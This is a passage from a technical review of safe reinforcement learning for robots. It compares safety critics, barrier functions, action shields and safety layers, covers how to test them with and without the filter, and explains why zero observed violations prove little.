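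On a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, violations occurred on 39% of test steps with the safety layer alone and on 0.6% when it was combined with the penalised policy. The next table gives the share of steps with a violation for this combination, and for plain TD3 as a reference.

| Task | Finished policy | Whole of training | Plain TD3, whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 0.63% | 0.63% | 62.56% |
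| Cart with pole | 0.00% | 1.77% | 20.01% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 0.17% | 5.36% | 42.22% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 0.17% | 1.56% | 12.35% |
| Car in traffic | 0.85% | 1.30% | 6.22% |

The quadrotor's finished policy looks almost perfect, but about one step in 19 broke a limit during training. Zhang and colleagues say they want a safe final policy and do not try to rule out violations during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for limits on total cost, finds the same gap on a running-humanoid task, where every method met its limit at the end but all except one had exceeded it earlier in training.

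### Learned barrier functions

A learned barrier function raises the same problem. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn one for systems with random, unknown dynamics. Their barrier $B$ is never negative and is high where the system is unsafe, the reverse of the earlier convention. It must be at most $\eta$ at the starting state and at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and its expected value may rise by at most $c$ per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most

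$$\frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $c = 0.0001$ and $\nu = 1$, for example, the chance of a violation within 500 steps is at most 6%.

Checking the third condition requires the expected value of $B$ at the next state. The method estimates this value from recorded transitions, giving more weight to those that resemble the current state and action. The estimate turns the search for a barrier into a linear program. The correction then replaces actions that violate the barrier's conditions.

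The estimated barrier approaches the true one as the data grows, so the bound is least reliable at the beginning. The theorem also applies only to a fixed policy. Updating the policy can alter the expected change in $B$, so the algorithm has to recompute the barrier after each update. Majumdar and colleagues' method allows a chosen probability of violation from the outset, so it does not aim to enforce a hard limit.

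### A critic that looks half a second ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains a safety critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall within the next $H$ steps. After each run, a program labels each step "unsafe" if the robot fell within the next $H$ steps and "safe" otherwise. A single fall therefore provides up to $H$ unsafe examples, compared with one under the earlier yes-or-no cost. Examples closest to the fall count most, and one 20 steps before it has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36.

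To handle the shifting data, the method stores safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draws 80% of each minibatch from the unsafe one, even after falls become rare. The critic also consists of five networks and averages the lowest 40% of their predictions. If the five networks estimate the chance of staying upright at 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.6, the critic outputs 0.7, the average of the lowest two, instead of 0.82, the average of all five.

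A closed-form shield then corrects the raw action $\hat a$, much like the formula of Dalal and colleagues. Let $g$ be the slope of the safety estimate with respect to the action, and $b$ the amount by which the estimate falls short of the required value. The executed action is

$$a^* = \hat a + \frac{[b]^+}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\rho}\; g$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions and $\rho = 1{,}000$. The term $\sigma^2/\rho$ comes from a slack variable, which weakens the correction when the networks disagree. Its effect depends on the slope. Suppose $\sigma = 0.3$ and a full correction would change a single push by 0.5. With a slope of 0.1, the shield still applies almost all of it. With a slope of 0.01, it applies only 0.26.

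Early in training, the five networks are likely to disagree. The pessimistic average makes the shield intervene more often, but the slack makes each intervention smaller. The correction may also point in the wrong direction, because it follows the slope of an untrained network.

All training took place in simulation, and the published results include success rates after training but not the number of falls during it. One test approximated an unconverged policy by adding large random errors to the robot's actions after the critic had been trained. Without a shield, the policy soon failed almost every time, while the shielded robot still completed a large share of its runs. A trained safety critic can therefore protect the robot from bad actions, which suggests that the main danger during joint training comes from a critic that is still learning.

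Even after training, the critic classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground, where it had trained, and 17.6% on uneven ground. On average, it gave warning 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a fall on flat ground and 25 steps (0.5 seconds) before one on uneven ground. With a longer horizon of $H = 50$, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious, and the robot did worse than with $H = 25$.

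### A filter that becomes stricter during training

FAITH replaces the formula with a second network that learns to correct actions. The filter network outputs a change to the raw action, and training minimises

$$\lVert a^* - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[Q_e(s,a^*) + \delta\big]^+$$

where $Q_e$ is the critic for the worst future violation and $\delta$ a safety margin. The filter starts out changing almost nothing, and the safety weight $\lambda$ rises as training proceeds. This prevents an untrained critic from dictating the robot's actions, and it lets unsafe actions through that the critic can learn from. The price is that the filter gives little protection at the start.

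Even with a perfect critic and no margin, the filter can let the cart pass the wall if the weight $\lambda$ is too low. When the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.5 m/s with a raw push of 0.9, $\lambda$ must be above about 16 for the best compromise to be the safe push of 0.44. With $\lambda = 5$, the filter would execute 0.74, and the cart would stop almost 2 cm beyond the wall.

FAITH's tests on a system like the cart show the same threshold effect. Among runs that started in the safe set, all stayed within the limits with the standard final weight, 99.99% did with half that weight, and almost none did with a quarter of the standard weight. The weight has to pass through this low range during training.

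The critic also needs examples of safe responses, so in some runs FAITH executes a *backup actor*, a separate network trained to choose the action with the lowest estimated danger. It also keeps old unsafe transitions in a large buffer. Without the backup runs, the average safety rate in the cart-like task fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between training runs.

A simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk without entering protected areas. It did so in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, with about two violations. Under strong pushes, the safety rate was 85%, though some of these violations may have been unavoidable. These figures also describe safety at the end of training. In the cart-like task, the evaluation used the safest of three late versions of each network. The paper does not count violations during training, and it states that learning errors leave the controller without a formal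 guarantee.

### Reducing the early violations

The most direct remedy is to pretrain the critic on previously recorded failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow the buffer to start with such data. But real logs contain few violations and omit many of the states that an untrained policy reaches. Pretraining therefore probably prevents the most obvious collisions, but the critic can still fail to recognize new kinds of failure.

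Conservative estimates help when the critic has some data but not enough, but not when it has none, as the failures at a zero threshold show. Too much caution also slows learning, because the system never tries the safe actions that the critic wrongly rejects.

If training starts in simulation, the early failures do no damage. If the designer then freezes the critic, the correction stays fixed on the real system, but the simulator may differ from reality. The critic's higher error rate on uneven ground gives some idea of that risk. If the critic keeps learning on the real robot, which the receding-horizon paper proposes as a next step, its safe set can change again, and a bad update can make it less safe.

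Only a certified inner set offers a hard guarantee from the first step. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention methods from 2017 and 2018 that start with a known safe set and a default controller, but exclude them from their comparison because these methods require that prior knowledge. For the cart, a designer who relies on only half of the motor's braking power can certify speeds up to 0.45 m/s at 0.8 m. With full braking, speeds up to 0.63 m/s would be safe, so learning could enlarge the certified set.

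The certified correction must act last, after any learned one. A mistake in the learned network can then reduce reward but cannot take the system out of the inner set. To enlarge that set, the designer has to verify the new states instead of relying on the critic's estimate. Yun and colleagues do this by simulating a learned backup controller. Such verification requires an accurate model, which most users of safety critics lack.

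### Building the limit into the policy

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) shapes the policy network itself instead of correcting its actions. The constraint is linear, $Cs \le d$, and a buffer of width $r$ lies just inside it. Throughout the buffer, the method forces the network's output to be an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). The policy must then push the state away from the limit everywhere in the buffer.

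To prove this, it is enough to check the buffer's corners. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the error of an affine approximation to the dynamics and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, the condition at every corner is

$$C(s_{t+1} - s_t) \le -2\varepsilon\,\Delta t$$

Every state in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners. Since the policy and the approximate dynamics are both affine, a policy that pushes the system away from the limit at every corner also does so throughout the buffer. The buffer must also be wide enough that the system cannot cross it in one step.

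Suppose the cart has a speed limit of 0.8 m/s instead of a wall. One step changes the speed by at most 0.1 m/s, so a buffer from 0.7 to 0.8 m/s is wide enough. The buffer has four corners, one for each combination of those two speeds with the two ends of the rail. If the policy brakes hard enough at all four corners, the cart never exceeds the limit. The theory covers only quantities that the action changes directly, so it does not apply to the cart's distance from the wall.

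The method does not need the equations of motion, but the estimate of $\varepsilon$ must not be too low. Bouvier and colleagues also write that it "relies on its convergence to guarantee safety". A half-trained policy can be affine in the buffer and still accelerate at one of the corners, and nothing else stops it. A designer could check the corners after each update and run only the policies that pass, but would still have to keep exploration noise out of the buffer or make it small enough that the condition holds with the noise included.

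## Testing the correction, and the policy without it

Tests can expose a false assumption before it causes damage, but only if they demand more of the correction than a trained policy would. A sensible order is to check the safe set offline, run the correction with bad policies before any learning, log what it does during training, and then test the trained policy with the correction on and off.

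### Before any learning

The offline check first tests the safe set. A program picks states throughout the set, with extra ones along its edge, and computes the corrected action for several raw actions in each state. It then predicts the next state under every extreme disturbance and checks that this state is also in the set. If any state has no safe action, or any next state lies outside the set, the set or the code is wrong.

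This check cannot find an error in the model, because it relies on the same model. If the cart's motor brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of the 1 m/s² the model assumes, every state still passes the check, but a cart at the edge of the set moving at 0.5 m/s would stop 3 cm beyond the wall. The designer also has to compare the model's predictions with measurements.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, set the disturbance bound for a quadrotor's safety filter from measured prediction errors. In simulation, they applied random actions from random starting states and used the largest error, 0.0205, as the bound. On a real quadrotor, with a simpler linear model, the largest error was 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they set the bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, 0.0515. The smaller bound makes the filter less conservative,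 but some of the measured errors exceed it, and the safety proof does not apply to those.

The tests also need starting states from which the system can stay safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random state, check whether their filter can find a safe plan from it, and draw again if it cannot.

The next step is to run the correction with policies that have learned nothing. Random actions are easy to generate but test a system with inertia only weakly. Ten independent random pushes over one second typically change the cart's speed by about 0.18 m/s, while a full push held for that second changes it by 1 m/s. A deliberately bad policy, such as one that always pushes fully to the right, is a harder test. The cart speeds up until the correction intervenes, then follows the edge of the safe set until it stops at the wall. Any violation at this stage points to a fault in the correction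 or its assumptions. On real hardware, the designer can set the software limit well short of the physical one for these runs.

A bad policy can also come from training. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets. To test it, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end. A hidden seal kept the sweets inside, so a policy trained on the demonstrations learned a movement that would spill the sweets from an open bag. The researchers also ran the filter with a strong policy and found no unnecessary interventions. This second test matters because a correction that never lets the system move would pass every safety test.

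### What to record during and after training

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations separately for each constraint, both during training and in operation, because a single total does not show which one is being violated. The log should also contain the intervention rate, the size of each correction and every step on which the solver found no safe action.

With slack variables, the solver always returns an action, so the log has to record the slack instead. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the state constraints this way. In simulation, their quadrotor broke a limit on 0.22% of training steps with the filter and on 82.8% with neither a filter nor a penalty. They attribute the violations with the filter to the softening. At 50 steps a second, 0.22% is about one violation every nine seconds.

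Storing the raw action as well gives an early indication of how the policy would behave alone. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* writes the filter's condition as $g^\top a \ge b$ and measures how far the policy's own action $\mu(s)$ falls short of it:

$$\nu(s) = \big[\,b(s) - g(s)^\top \mu(s)\,\big]^+$$

For robots whose actions set their velocity directly, the paper proves that these shortfalls do not build up. If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the robot starts in the safe set, the barrier function never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast the filter lets the robot approach an obstacle. With $\bar\nu = 0.1$ m/s and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot comes at most 5 cm closer than the filter would allow, so a 6 cm margin prevents a collision. But the bound on $\nu$ must hold in the states the policy visits without the filter, and a log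 recorded with the filter on may not include those states.

The last step is therefore to freeze the network's weights and run it with the correction on and off, from the same starting states. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) used such pairs to test robot policies. In one set of 200 pairs, a filter with an exact simulator raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%. It made 50 unsafe episodes safe, but also made 3 safe episodes unsafe. The averages don't show those three episodes, which are the best places to look for a fault in the filter.

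### A drone that had not yet learned to fly

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, ran many of these tests on a simulated drone in indoor mazes. They trained the policy by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, using about 83,000 accelerations chosen by an expert controller. The expert knows the map, whereas the policy receives 32 laser distances, its velocity and guidance from a route planner. Training uses no critic or exploration noise. The study is therefore good evidence about the correction, whose guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained, but weaker evidence about how DDPG would learn with the correction in place.

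The planner covers the route with overlapping ellipsoids of position and velocity. In each one, a barrier condition limits the safe accelerations to an ellipse with centre $v$. The layer starts at this centre and moves towards the raw acceleration $\hat a$ in ten steps:

$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \gamma_k\Big[\,a^k - \hat a + 2m\, q(a^k)^{k}\, M\,(a^k - v)\Big], \qquad q(a) = (a-v)^\top M (a-v)$$

The index $k$ runs from 0 to 9, the matrix $M$ describes the ellipse's shape, and $q(a) \le 1$ inside it. The term $a^k - \hat a$ pulls the result towards the raw action, and the last term pushes it back towards the centre. Findeisen and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight $m$ and small enough steps $\gamma_k$, every intermediate result stays inside the ellipse. The computer can therefore stop after a fixed number of steps with a safe action, though not exactly the nearest one. For the cart,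 where safe pushes range from −1 to 0.44, a raw push of 0.9 becomes 0.44 after the first step.

Before training, every drone flight without the safety layer hit a wall. With the layer on, none did, but none reached its goal either, because the network could not yet navigate.

After training, they flew each policy through six new narrow mazes from six starting states, with three training seeds, for a total of 108 flights per table entry. The first number in each entry is how many flights reached the goal, and the second is how many touched a wall; the rest ran out of time.

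| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer added | Trained without layer, no layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

No flight with the layer touched a wall. Training with the layer helped the drone reach its goal only when data was scarce. When tested without the layer, policies trained with it reached fewer goals at every data size than policies trained without it, so they had come to depend on it.

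The 60 arrivals in the first row show what can happen when a designer adds a filter after training. The layer stopped the drone before one bend. The laser scan and the next waypoint then stayed the same, so the network kept producing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The policy trained with the layer produced a similar forward acceleration at this point but a different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two components, enough forward acceleration remained after the correction to keep the drone moving.

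Despite the zeros in the last column, the policy trained without the layer sometimes touched walls. In 72 further mazes, the version with 10,000 examples did so on 18 of its 1,296 flights. With the layer switched on, the same network touched none, but fewer flights reached the goal overall.

Two other tests simulated faults in the learner. In one, the researchers held the first proposed acceleration for an extra second. The unfiltered drones hit walls in more than half the flights, but the filtered drone hit none because the layer corrected the old proposal for the current state at every step. In the other, the researchers updated partly trained networks during flight, and the unfiltered policy hit walls in nearly all flights. About two thirds of the filtered policy's proposals were unsafe, but every executed acceleration satisfied the constraint.

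Even with the full dataset, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals. The ellipse excludes many harmless accelerations, so frequent corrections do not mean that the drone was often about to crash. In a separate test, the typical unsafe proposal lay only about 2% outside the ellipse, so the log should record the size of the corrections as well as their number. The guarantee covers only motion without disturbances. In gusts of wind, some flights left their ellipsoid even though every acceleration had satisfied the constraint.

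### Does the policy become safe by itself?

Testing the policy without the correction matters most if the designer plans to remove the correction. If the correction stays on permanently, this test mainly shows how much the policy relies on it.

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, conclude that their quadrotor policy learns safe behaviour. They trained it with PPO behind a layer that limits roll and pitch to 60° and requires the rotation to settle. With the layer off, the quadrotor flew an average of 6 to 7 cm from the path it was trained on, compared with 16 cm for a policy trained without the layer. These distances measure accuracy, and they give no count of tilt violations with the layer off, so the result does not show that the policy is safe without the layer.

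Their tests with the layer on also show why the log should include the action the motors deliver. On the training path, the exact version of the layer prevented every roll violation. When the quadrotor started far from its path, it broke the limit in 3,069 episodes and rolled to almost 100°. (The paper reports 200 episodes, but the counts go up to 4,096, the number of parallel simulations in training.) The solver found a solution at every step, so a log of infeasible steps would have been empty. The tilt constraints cover only the next step and omit the motors' limits, so the solver probably returned torques the motors could not produce.

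Cinun and Hu counted how often their four-legged robot collided or fell on the training maps. The policy trained with their recoverability filter failed in 4.9% of episodes with the filter off and 0.3% with it on. For a policy trained with a filter that checks only the current clearance, the corresponding rates were 20.7% and 8.0%. Training with the recoverability filter produced a safer policy, but switching the filter off still raised its failure rate about sixteenfold.

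An older study found the same pattern in a different kind of system. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to run two household batteries next to a solar panel. The batteries must always hold enough energy to supply the house for an hour if the grid connection fails. Over 50 simulated days, the largest shortfall was 0.00000006 kWh with the full safety layer. When they switched off the part of the layer that protects this reserve, the shortfall rose to 0.40 kWh. A second agent, which had trained without that part and paid a penalty for shortfalls instead, reached 0.67 kWh. Training behind the layer reduced the worst violation but did not prevent it. (The tiny first figure comes from the solver's tolerance, so a program that counts violations needs a tolerance too.)

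### Why the results differ

The reward accounts for much of the difference. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random environments. The penalty in the table lowers the reward when the policy proposes an unsafe action.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
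| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

If a filter corrects unsafe actions but the policy isn't penalized for proposing them, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing them. When the filter was removed, a policy trained this way did worse than one trained without a filter. Training with the penalty alone gave almost the same result as training with both, so the policy's success without the filter came almost entirely from the penalty. The filter served to prevent collisions during training.

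*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can reach the best performance the constraints allow, if the same filter stays on afterwards. The result does not require the policy to be safe without the filter, so it is not a mistake for the learner to rely on it.

The strength of the penalty matters too, especially when the task pulls the system towards its limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had their simulated quadrotor follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The highest possible return was 250.

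| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weight that was best with the filter left the policy almost useless without it. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return, but the policy still broke limits, as every policy in the study did. Violations therefore need to be counted even when the policy has a good return or tracks accurately without the filter. A penalty can also reduce success when the filter stays on. When Cinun and Hu removed their penalty, success in the least familiar environment rose from 61.4% to 76.2%, though it fell slightly in the most familiar one.

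Missing data is another cause. A filter that works keeps the system away from near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to respond to them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports that a SAC policy trained with a filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper's method generates near-collision states, computes the filter's action for each, and trains the policy to copy it. Policies trained this way that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter, but those that observed the whole scene still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

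A network trained to copy safe actions can still violate the constraints, because it reproduces those actions only approximately. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, a network driving a simulated racing car copied an expert whose filter prevented every violation, but it still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes, compared with 55 for a network that copied the unfiltered expert.

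### How little zero violations can show

Suppose each test episode has the same probability $p$ of a violation, and the outcome of one episode does not affect another. The chance of $n$ episodes without a violation is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

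| Episodes, all without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that violates a limit in 1.9% of episodes, like the performance-oriented suspension controller, passes a five-episode test 91% of the time, since $0.981^5 \approx 0.91$. A tester needs 157 episodes to have a 95% chance of observing at least one violation.

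Real tests often provide less information than these figures suggest, because episodes with the same network or in the same place tend to fail together. In the drone study, all six wall contacts in the table happened at one bend with one training seed. Each policy flew each maze from six starting states, so this was probably one failure repeated from every start. Every count of arrivals and contacts in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests a policy's six flights through a maze nearly always ended the same way. If so, 108 flights provide only as much information as 18 independent ones, and zero contacts are compatible with a contact rate as high as 15%, rather than 2.7%.

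Results can vary just as much between training seeds. For one method in the racing study, six networks trained with different seeds had 8, 25, 12, 73, 18 and 13 violating episodes out of 120. If all six had the same violation rate, the counts would typically have been within four or five of their average of 25. A tester with only one of these networks could have reported a rate as low as 7% or as high as 61%. Testing several independently trained networks and reporting the count for each shows this variation.

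Neither assumption holds well while the policy is still learning. Each update changes the probability of a violation, and successive policies share most of their weights and data, so their failures are related. At best, 500 training episodes without a violation put an upper limit on the average violation rate across all the policies that ran, not on the rate of the latest one. If the policy changed substantially five episodes ago, only those five test the new behaviour, and the limit is back at 45%. To estimate the rate for one policy, the tester has to freeze its weights.

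Even then, a trained policy may complete hundreds of episodes without needing the correction, and these episodes hardly test it.
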